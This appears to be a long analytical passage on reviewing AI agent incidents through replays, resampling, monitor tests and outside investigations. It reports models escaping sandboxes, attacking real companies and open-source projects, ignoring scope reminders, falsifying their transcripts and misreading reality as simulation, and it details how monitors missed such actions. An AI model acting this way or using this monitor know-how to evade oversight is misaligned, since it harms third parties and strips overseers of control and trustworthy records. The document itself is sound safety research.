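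Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than these tools, mainly because its researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning and answers. That seems reasonable while the tools are new, but all three can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among them is only partial confirmation. Dubach warns that if developers start rewarding models for activations that the tools translate as harmless, models may learn to produce those activations without behaving any better.

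### How this compares with interviewing a person

Reviewers of human work face some of the same problems. For example, nobody checked whether the Israeli soldiers' explanations of their successes were correct. People also speak more freely when it is safe, as it is for pilots in their confidential reports to NASA. Mythos 5's private answers look similar, but a pilot has a licence to protect, and nobody knows whether a model has a corresponding motive or what it would be.

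A model is easier to question than an engineer in one respect, because the interviewer can start again. A leading question may alter what an engineer remembers, but Anthropic could return to the same point in a transcript and ask the model in a different way, with no trace of the first attempt. Reviewers should use this advantage to ask open questions before pointed ones and to report how the answers varied, instead of quoting the most revealing one.

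An engineer who was present at the event may remember things that nobody recorded, such as a worry she kept to herself. A model restarted from a transcript has only the text to go on, as an outsider would. The engineer's colleagues can also confirm or dispute her account from what they saw. Copies of the same model can't provide an independent check, because they share its training and probably its biases.

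An interview may also improve what a person does next. An engineer who realises she misread an alert may read the next one more carefully. When Anthropic suggested to the internal research model that its reasoning had been biased, the model at least partly agreed in every answer, and in 28% of answers it also changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. But those admissions existed only in the copies of the transcript that Anthropic used for its questions, so the next run would begin without them unless Anthropic put the lesson into the model's training or instructions.

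## Replaying events to separate a robust success from a lucky one

A reviewer can return a model to the same moment hundreds of times and count how often it behaves well again, instead of asking it why it behaved well. Accident investigators can't do this with a human operator. An airline can recreate a difficult landing in a simulator, but the pilot will remember the first one and will get better or more nervous with each attempt. A restarted model has no memory of earlier attempts, so they can't affect how it behaves.

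### How resampling works

Resampling has five steps:

1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before the action under review.
2. Leave the text before that point alone, or change one thing in it, such as a company's name.
3. Run the model from there many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so the continuations differ.
4. Grade each continuation by whether the model took the action.
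5. Compare the rates for the different versions of the text.

A reviewer needs to replay the event both unedited, to see how often the model would do the same again, and with edits, to see what its choice depended on. Suppose a model stands down in 95 of 100 unedited replays, but in only 10 of 100 after somebody removes one line from a web page it had read. The first figure alone could make the model seem safer than it is, because the next run may not include that line.

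If a continuation is longer than one action, something has to supply the results of the model's commands, because the original systems have changed or belong to somebody else. Anthropic had a Claude model write plausible results. These can differ from what a real computer would have returned, and each one affects the next action, so long continuations are less trustworthy than short ones.

A rate measured from one point is also not a rate per run. In AISI's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model began this attack in 83% of restarts from one point in the transcript. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions of any kind in only nine of the model's 43 original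 runs, or 21%. Most runs may never have reached such a point. To estimate how often the attack would happen, a reviewer has to multiply:

chance of the attack in a run = chance that the run reaches the point × chance of the attack from there

If one run in 20 reached it, about 4% of runs would include the attack.

### The model that stopped at a real company

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July, one looked better than the others because, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*, the internal research model involved was the only one that had stopped itself.

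The model was attacking a practice target when the evaluation software shut the target down, because it was set to run for only 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the real internet. It tested whether this internet was real and decided that it was a sealed replica. It assumed the neighbouring machines were other contestants' practice targets and got into one of them. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

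Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions. The researchers also tried edited versions. In some, they wrote the start of the model's next piece of reasoning and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling.

| Version | Continuations in which the model stood down |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning starts by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
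| Reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning starts by stating that the target is real | 100% |

The model therefore seems to have stopped for the right reason, since it never stopped when the company looked fictitious. But it continued in about 17 of every 18 restarts with the same real company name, so the success was lucky even if its cause was good.

The fair comparison for the 100% stand-down rate is the 14% with the neutral statement, because in both versions somebody else had written part of the model's reasoning. The gap is still very large, but the researchers had given the model the conclusion it usually failed to reach, that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from the earlier stretch where it was testing the internet, 75% of the time it concluded that everything was simulated. So this model reliably stands down once it accepts that a target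 is real, but it often fails to accept this. A developer who wanted more stand-downs would probably gain most by improving how the model interprets evidence, or by having something outside the model tell it that the target is real.

The 5.5% covers only ten actions. If each window of ten carries the same independent chance of stopping, then:

chance of stopping within ten windows = 1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 = 43%

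If the decisions are fully correlated, the figure stays at 5.5% however long anyone waits. Longer continuations would help to show whether the decisions are independent or fully correlated. Out of 1,000 restarts, about 55 would stop in the first window. About 52 of the other 945 would stop in the second if the decisions are independent, and none would if they are fully correlated. But the extra actions would rest on more invented results. Even 43% would be a poor safeguard, because an agent can do a lot of damage in 100 actions inside somebody else's system.

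How far to trust the 5.5% figure also depends on the number of restarts and the accuracy of the grader. If the figure came from 11 stand-downs in 200 restarts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The grader was itself a language model, and if it wrongly counted 3% of continuations as stand-downs, those errors would account for more than half of the 5.5%. That seems unlikely, though, because the same grader found no stand-downs when the company looked fictitious.

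The reviewer also has to decide what counts as stopping. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it did not give up the task either. It always looked for another target that might be simulated, and Anthropic thinks this could have led it to mistake another real system for a simulated one.

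### Evidence, reminders and a way out

The same method can compare possible remedies, and the results differ from one model to another.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Adding signs that the system was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45% of continuations, the same share as without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine it was using was live on the public internet ended the uploads by the original route, and the model then still looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of continuations.

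Claude Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company it attacked was real, so a record showing that the business had existed for years made little difference. The model engaged with the company's website in 67% of continuations with the record and 69% without it. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model read the site without changing anything. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero. A reviewer who had tested only Mythos 5 might have recommended clearer signs that the target is real for every model, which would not have helped with Opus 4.7.

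Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect on Mythos 5 depended on how recently it had appeared:

| Model turns between the reminder and the harmful action | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Within a few turns, the model's own recent activity seems to outweigh an instruction. The table may exaggerate how fast this happens. If the turns in between were copied unchanged from the original run, they show a model reading the reminder and ignoring it. Judging by the 90% figure, a model that had actually received the reminder three turns earlier would usually have stopped then.

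Momentum was even stronger in the AISI incident. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic edited Mythos 5's notes to itself to warn of harm to real people. When the warning came before the attack, the model began the attack in 13% of restarts instead of 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of restarts, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. As Kumari describes it, AISI's separate investigation (2026) had similar findings, with the model often acknowledging the risk of harm and carrying on.

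Based on these figures, the attack failed almost entirely because of the maintainer's judgement and the time limit. The maintainer refused the code twice, and then the session ran out of time. Without the limit, the model would probably have kept trying, since its training so rarely led it to end the attack.

The most effective change for the internal research model was giving it a permitted way to stop. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made it impossible, by using a specific command and giving a valid justification. When the model was restarted at the point where it found that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When it was restarted later, after it had deliberated about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases. So the option works best early, before the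 model has found another way to continue.

Something similar had already happened by accident in Anthropic's fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model's trained conduct held at first, when it recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the evaluation software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, but it explored further between attempts and eventually took administrator control of a stranger's machine. Developers who add an abort command should test it as carefully as any other safeguard, because a model that cannot stop may do what this one did.

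### Running monitors on past events

Developers can also replay an event to check whether a new safeguard would have caught it. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it reran the model with the new monitoring in a small set of internal environments where the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

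OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the model took or how many the monitoring caught. The model did not always repeat its original misconduct in the replays, because of randomness and because the reconstruction was imperfect. A reviewer therefore needs to compare the number of alerts with the number of replays in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaves in 6 of 20 replays and the monitor flags 5 of those 6, it has caught about 83% of the cases. The other 14 replays only show how often it raises false alarms.

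The severity ratings are also worth rechecking, because two of the missed cases may be low in severity judged by what happened but more serious judged by what could have happened. In one, the model started a second coding agent with its approval checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. This caused no harm, but when an agent at Anthropic started subagents in a similar way, one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The other case was the sweeping shutdown command that happened to time out.

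Anthropic instead tested its monitors by running them over the recorded transcripts of the same three incidents. It tried the cyberattack-blocking filters that ship with its commercial models, an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, and auto mode, which checks each action its coding agent proposes before the action runs.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
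| Filters against cyberattacks | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% | Blocked 55% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% during the attack |

The filters have the best record, but their record is the least informative. They would have stopped all three incidents because a single flagged turn ends the session. But they also reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, and they flagged many turns before any of the models had reached the internet. They would have prevented the incidents by stopping the evaluations, which is why Anthropic does not use them there. A monitor that flagged every run would catch every past incident, so a test like this needs uneventful runs of the same kind of task for comparison.

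Auto mode did badly on the research model, perhaps because it was instructed not to block intended hacking exercises and this run looked like one. The difference between block rates of 66% and 7% matters more in practice than it appears, because auto mode brings in the user after three blocks in a row. If blocks were independent, any three consecutive actions would trigger this 29% of the time at the higher rate and about once in 2,900 times at the lower. Real blocks probably cluster, so three in a row may be more likely at the lower rate than this estimate suggests. The benefit also depends on whether a user is there to answer.

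A recorded transcript can't show what the model would have done after a block, since nothing blocked it in the original run. Anthropic restarted the models from some of the actions that would have been blocked. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route and met another block. Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely continued its attack. Anthropic ran only a limited number of restarts and doesn't know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got past a block.

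The offline monitor failed on the most serious incident. Its input included Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and it classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, commands and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor catch harm. In the research model's transcript, the monitor raised the alarm because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. When the monitor saw only the commands and results, it flagged nothing. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught both incidents but produced more false alarms.

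This second result is also less secure than it appears in the table. The monitor depended on the model recognising what it had done, and resampling had shown that the model seldom stood down when it recognised a real company. In most repeats of this event, the model might well have written nothing for the monitor to find. The stand-down and the alert probably depended on the same piece of luck, although they look like two separate safeguards that worked.

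Anthropic also reports, without giving a rate, that the live monitors it has since introduced to block escape attempts reliably catch the behaviour in these transcripts. This is weak evidence, because monitors designed with those incidents in mind would be expected to catch them. OpenAI's replay has the same weakness. A developer could get better evidence by withholding some past events from the monitor's designers and using them only for the final test.

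### Newer models at the same decision points

A reviewer can also put a different model into an old transcript, as if that model had taken the earlier actions. Anthropic did this with nine models at points just before the harmful actions. The first three rows below give the share that did not proceed on the next turn. The last row gives the share that stood down within ten actions, starting from the point where the research model originally stopped. Most of the figures are approximate.

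| Decision point | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to the malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model turns to neighbouring machines | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |
| Research model recognises a real company | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

Anthropic concludes that both newer models are generally less likely to misbehave, and most of the table supports this. But Opus 5 ranges from never proceeding to almost always proceeding. Replaying only the first event would have made it look safe, and replaying only the second would have shown no improvement. At the second point, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, more often than either of the newer models.

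Mythos 5.1 did well at all three points before an attack. From the last point, where the transcript already contained a long series of break-ins, it stopped attacking in only 14% of continuations. The measures differ between points, so the size of the drop is only approximate, but it fits other signs that models seldom abandon an attack once it is part of their context.

The choice of transcripts also favors the newer models. Each of the first three points was found because a particular model did something harmful there, so another model would probably look better at that point even if it were no safer overall. The bias is reversed in the last row, where the point stands out because the research model stopped there, and that model beat every other model except Mythos 5.1. The AISI comparison has the same bias as the first three points, because its restarts began where Mythos 5 was known to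 have begun the attack. The three other models that Kumari mentions began it in 0% to 13% of restarts. A fairer test would also run the older models on transcripts in which Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 had misbehaved.

A further problem with giving one model another's history is that the new model might never have reached that point by itself. It may also carry on with a plan it would not have made, or behave more cautiously because the earlier text does not read like its own. Anthropic warns that these replays are not a reliable guide to how often the newer models would do such things, especially as most lasted a single turn.

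### Building the situation again from the start

The alternative is to recreate the conditions of an incident and let each model choose its own actions. Anthropic used an automated auditor, itself an AI system, to build such simulations. In one, the model was given a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

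Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look almost the same here, although they had differed widely at one of the decision points. These rates are probably too high for ordinary conditions, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission, so the rates can't be used as a forecast.

A second set of simulations involved ordinary software and data work that could not be finished without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that newer models have generally improved than that Mythos 5 was uniquely bad.

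The third simulation was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. This shows that the simulation was a real test, at least for a model with a tendency to cheat. Without that comparison, the production models' results would be weak evidence, because the simulation might have been one in which no model would attack. A similar comparison would make any replay that ends well more convincing.

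In November 2026, Anthropic published a test that uses working sandboxes instead of simulated ones. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. An agent that gets out lands in a second sandbox with no connection to the real world (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue*, 2026). Because real software responds to the agent's commands, the test avoids one weakness of the earlier replays.

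Six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios. The four newest looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of them. They went on to misuse what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Which figure measures containment depends on where the developer set the limit. If the limit was the sandbox's boundary, the newest models failed in a fifth to a third of scenarios. Some coverage, such as *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), mistakenly gives the misuse figures as the rate at which models tried to escape.

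Siren also tested remedies like those from the incident replays. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions, including a rule to stop and tell someone when a task needed access the model had not received. Models then reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The newest models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. The rules seem to have lasted better than the scope reminder did with Mythos 5, though the rules were tested on routine tasks and the reminder was tested during an attack already in progress.

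O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to test and tune auto mode. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the misuse cases offline, auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material in 96% to 100% of them. That is far better than its 7% on the research model's transcript, but the 7% covers every action in a long run, not just the first forbidden step. Auto mode may also do worse on unfamiliar cases, because Anthropic tuned it with the same test.

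### When the model is right about the simulation

Every replay and replication is artificial, and the newer models had said the simulated hacking exercise was artificial in every run where they took severely harmful actions. If they behave better when they think a situation is real, the 31% and 33% are overestimates. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* reports that O'Rahilly suggests this may be so, and says other Anthropic experiments found that Claude kept to its limits better when it thought a situation was real.

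The newer models' results may also look too good because the models suspected they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the replays of the AISI incident because of better training or because they recognized the test.

The training explanation has some direct support. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 in two ways. The copy that practised more often on tasks where the right response was to accept failure later scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Since both started from the same point, comparing them is cleaner than comparing separate models. But the scores measure reasoning in simulations, so the extra practice could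 also have changed how the model responds to being tested.

Siren's figures allow a rough check on the other explanation. Clubic reports that the four newest models voiced a suspicion of being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones, and that the researchers do not know whether suspicion or training made the newer models more careful. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no model ever misused anything when it had voiced a suspicion. All the misuse would then fall in the remaining scenarios:

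misuse rate without voiced suspicion = overall misuse rate / share of scenarios without voiced suspicion

For the newest models this is at most 1.6% / 33%, or about 5%, while for Mythos 5 it is at least 25.8% / 71%, or about 36%. Voiced suspicion therefore cannot explain most of the improvement, even on an assumption that favours the sceptics. Unvoiced suspicion could explain it, but the newest models would have had to suspect a test in about 96% of scenarios to bring a rate of 36% down to 1.6%. That is possible for models that have seen many tests, and a developer could look for it with interpretability tools that detect awareness a model does not write down.

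## Running, recording and publishing a review

A developer can replay an event only if somebody noticed it and kept the records. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety policies of eleven AI developers and found that about half describe a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. Companies may do more than they publish. A developer with such a framework could extend it to blocked and abandoned actions, but would first have to decide which are worth the effort.

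### Choosing which events to review

A busy sandbox may refuse thousands of requests a day, and most will be harmless, such as an attempt to download software from an unapproved address. Nobody can review them all. If staff pick whichever events look alarming, they will probably be swayed by how each one turned out. It is safer to write down the triggers in advance and base them on what could have happened. A blocked or abandoned action might trigger a review if:

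- success would have given the agent access to outside systems, other people's data, credentials or the safeguards themselves
- only one safeguard was left when the action stopped
- an earlier safeguard should have acted and did not
- the agent looked for another route after the block
- the model stood down partway through a harmful course of action
- the action stopped because of something that nobody had designed as a safeguard, such as a time-out.

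The first trigger would have covered the agent that failed to get online through OpenAI's package repository on 8 May 2026, eighteen days before others succeeded.

Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the blocks that met no trigger, to find out what the triggers miss. Suppose a sandbox records 100,000 such blocks in a few months, and staff read 200 of them and find 2 that deserved a review. The best estimate is that the triggers missed 1,000 events, although with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be from about 120 to 3,600. Even 120 missed events would be a good reason to widen the triggers.

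### What to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of records an investigator needs. The first is activity logs, which should cover every component and not just the model, because the software that connects a model to its tools (the scaffolding) can also cause a failure. The second is system documentation, including the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and a list of changes since the previous version. The third is a record of what the agent tried to do with each tool, how it got access, which errors came back, and what state the tool was in before and after.

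A success review also needs the monitor scores that raised no alert and the reason for each refusal. Many monitors score each action but raise an alert only above a threshold. The developer should keep the scores below the threshold too, because they show how close each action came to triggering an alert. For refusals, Kasneci and Kasneci offer a useful model. They recommend an auditable record of every action an agent carries out, including the policy rule that authorised it. The equivalent for a blocked action is the rule that blocked it. Without that record, a reviewer may be unable to tell a deliberate refusal from a fault that happened to block the action.

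The Hugging Face investigation shows how easily this evidence is lost. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it switched to a new copy of its package repository on 6 July, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. The transcripts METR received had no times for individual actions, so it had to estimate them, and it could check its method against only 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so METR could not run it. Restricting a dangerous model is sensible, but nobody can measure how often this one would behave the same way again until there is a safe way to run it.

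A developer should copy an affected system before cleaning it up, record the time of every action, and save the model so that authorised reviewers can restart it. It should also store network and server logs where the agent cannot alter them, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts.

How long to keep these records depends on how long a problem can go unnoticed. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement for other developers, with longer storage where agents have risky tools or tasks. But if a breach isn't detected, its records are still deleted on the default schedule. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 incident until August, and might never have found it if it had deleted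 its evaluation records after 30 days. Evaluation records usually contain less personal information than customers' conversations, so privacy is a weaker reason for deleting them early.

### One blocked action from start to finish

Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare its monthly sales report, but the table the agent needs has moved to a server it has no permission to use. The agent finds a colleague's password in an old log file and tries to log in with it. The server also requires a code sent to the colleague's phone, so the login fails. The agent then writes the report with last month's figures and labels them as old. Nobody has been harmed, and the user may not notice that anything happened.

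The event meets the first trigger because the agent tried to use a credential that nobody had given it. It also meets the third because a monitor scored the login attempt 0.4, just below its alert threshold of 0.5. Before deleting the password from the log file, staff save the transcript, the model version, the agent's permissions, the server's log and the monitor's scores.

The reviewers first ask why the agent made the attempt. Ezell and colleagues group the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent, and contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. The framework also applies to hazards, so reviewers can use it even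 when nobody has been harmed.

In this case, the contextual factors are the missing permission and the readable password. A possible system factor is an instruction never to return an unfinished report. The cognitive error is harder to identify. The agent may have misunderstood the situation and taken the password as permission to use the server, or it may have made a bad decision to log in despite knowing it had no permission. Clearer instructions might correct the misunderstanding but would probably do less to prevent such a decision.

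A framework for failures stops there, but a success review also has to explain why the attempt failed. The reviewers restart the agent 200 times from the moment it found the password. It tries to log in 140 times, and the server refuses every time. These refusals are weak evidence about the safeguard in general, because each one repeats the same test with the same account. The engineers learn more by reading the server's settings, which require a code for 57 of its 60 accounts. The other 3 don't require one because they belong to automated programs that have no phone.

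If the leaked password were equally likely to belong to any account, the agent would get in 5% of the times it tried, or in about 3.5% of the runs that reached this point (0.7 × 0.05). But automated programs also write most of the log files. If half of the passwords in such files belong to the exempt accounts, the share of runs rises to 35% (0.7 × 0.5). The second check worked as designed, but the company was also lucky that the agent found the password of an account that wasn't exempt.

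Sidhu and colleagues recommend that people who report incidents mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The same rule keeps a review from presenting a guess as a finding:

| Question | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What limit did the agent try to cross? | It tried to use a credential that it had not been given | Known |
| What stopped it? | The request for a code | Known |
| What should have acted earlier? | The model's trained conduct and the monitor | Known |
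| How often would the model try again? | In about 70% of restarts from this point | Estimated |
| Would the login check hold again? | Yes for 57 accounts, no for 3 | Known |
| How often does an agent find a password like this? | No data yet | Unknown |
| Did the agent think it had permission? | Its reasoning does not mention permission | Unknown |

Each finding should lead to a change with a named owner and a date. Here the company would start with the three exempt accounts, because the next agent to try one would get in. It would also search its other log files for passwords and give agents a simple way to request access. The reviewers would then repeat the restarts. If the agent now tries the password in 16 of 200 runs instead of 140, the request route has helped a great deal, but the login check is still needed to stop the remaining attempts.

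### Tests that fit the past too closely

The developer can also turn the event into a permanent test that every new model and monitor has to pass. OpenAI similarly turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations before it restored access. Such tests are useful for checking whether a known problem has come back, but they are a poor way to estimate how the model will behave in situations nobody has reviewed, because the developer has already used the same cases to decide what to change.

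Suppose engineers adjust a monitor until it catches 95% of breaches like the ones they have reviewed, but it catches only 30% of other kinds. If 60% of future breaches resemble the reviewed ones, it will catch:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69%

A developer that tested the monitor only on its reviewed cases would report 95%. Testing on events withheld from the monitor's engineers would give a fairer figure. The developer has to withhold whole events, because 200 restarts of the sales-report case are nearly the same test, and giving the engineers half of them would reveal the answer to the rest. The withheld events also become less useful as a test each time engineers see the results and adjust the monitor, because the monitor is then partly fitted to those events.

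Training a model on reviewed cases is riskier still. A model trained on the sales-report case might learn to ask for access whenever it lacks a permission, or it might learn only to avoid passwords in log files. Versions of the test with a different task, a different kind of credential and no log file would help show which it had learned. OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions better during long runs. This is a more general remedy than penalising one kind of escape, but it may still work best in situations like those that prompted it.

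Developers also have to be careful about training on what a model wrote before it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. If a developer penalised every suspicious sentence found in a review, the model's transcripts could become cleaner without its behaviour improving, leaving less evidence for the next review.

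Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which a hacking exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has now added such a test but expects other gaps remain. It also searched its training for a single root cause of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident and did not find one. When developers don't know why a model misbehaved, they have little basis for predicting which other situations a retrained model will handle well.

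### What outside reviewers were allowed to see

A developer that reviews its own safeguards has an interest in finding that they work. In late July 2026, METR called for outsiders to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how far an agent might have gone in other circumstances, and which parts of training produced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

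METR agreed much narrower terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could answer seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

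| Access that METR recommends | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the activity of agents that used the main message board, almost all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
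| Retraining without parts of the data | None, for the same reason |

The time was short for the amount of material. To read every transcript in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many were millions of words or word fragments long.

The repeat visits greatly improved the investigation. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them. With so few messages, the share covered could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but OpenAI estimated it at roughly 30% from a larger check. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which METR already had. METR learned only then that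 agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

This check would be just as useful in a success review, where the choice of transcripts matters even more because a search for signs of intrusion will tend to miss the agents that saw an opportunity and did not take it.

OpenAI also had some control over what METR published. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased other passages. METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR accepted computing credits but no payment. However, it acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its drafting and redaction decisions.

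Critics objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow, and that the investigation left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. METR's access to future incidents does depend on OpenAI's goodwill, and some critics would not call the report independent at all for that reason. But the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company evidently did not use its control to remove everything unflattering. The narrow scope probably did more harm than the redactions. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so readers can learn from the report what the agents did but not whether the safeguards worked well.

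METR's agreement with Anthropic is wider. It initially lasts eight weeks and covers all four of Anthropic's incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Both sides must agree to any extension, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can also read transcripts from outside the incident periods. This access may be the most valuable term for learning from successes, because it could let METR compare the runs that went wrong with runs in which a model had a similar opportunity and behaved well.

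Preparing for the investigation had already helped, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. Other developers could get the same benefit by agreeing on terms with a reviewer before anything goes wrong, when neither side knows which findings the terms would protect.

### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws mostly cover incidents that have caused harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", as Sidhu and colleagues set out. Two, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, count only if somebody is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic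 risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Suppose an agent tries to copy a model's weights to an outside server and a network restriction stops it at the last step. This would be one of the most important successes a developer could review, but the clause on weights would not require the developer to tell anyone. The deception clause might apply if the agent had deceived the developer along the way. It refers to a model that uses deception to subvert controls, which could include a failed attempt. If so, it would be the only part of the law that might require a company to report a safeguard that worked. However, the clause exempts evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, and many of the known cases come from evaluations.

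The Hugging Face attack may not qualify. Nobody died, and METR found that the agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people, although they often reasoned about evading automated security checks. Lawyers could argue over whether those checks count as the developer's controls and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to elicit deception. The failed login in the invented case would almost certainly not qualify, because it doesn't suggest a catastrophic risk.

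New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, so it has the same gap. An earlier version would have tied reports to critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but not of near misses. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

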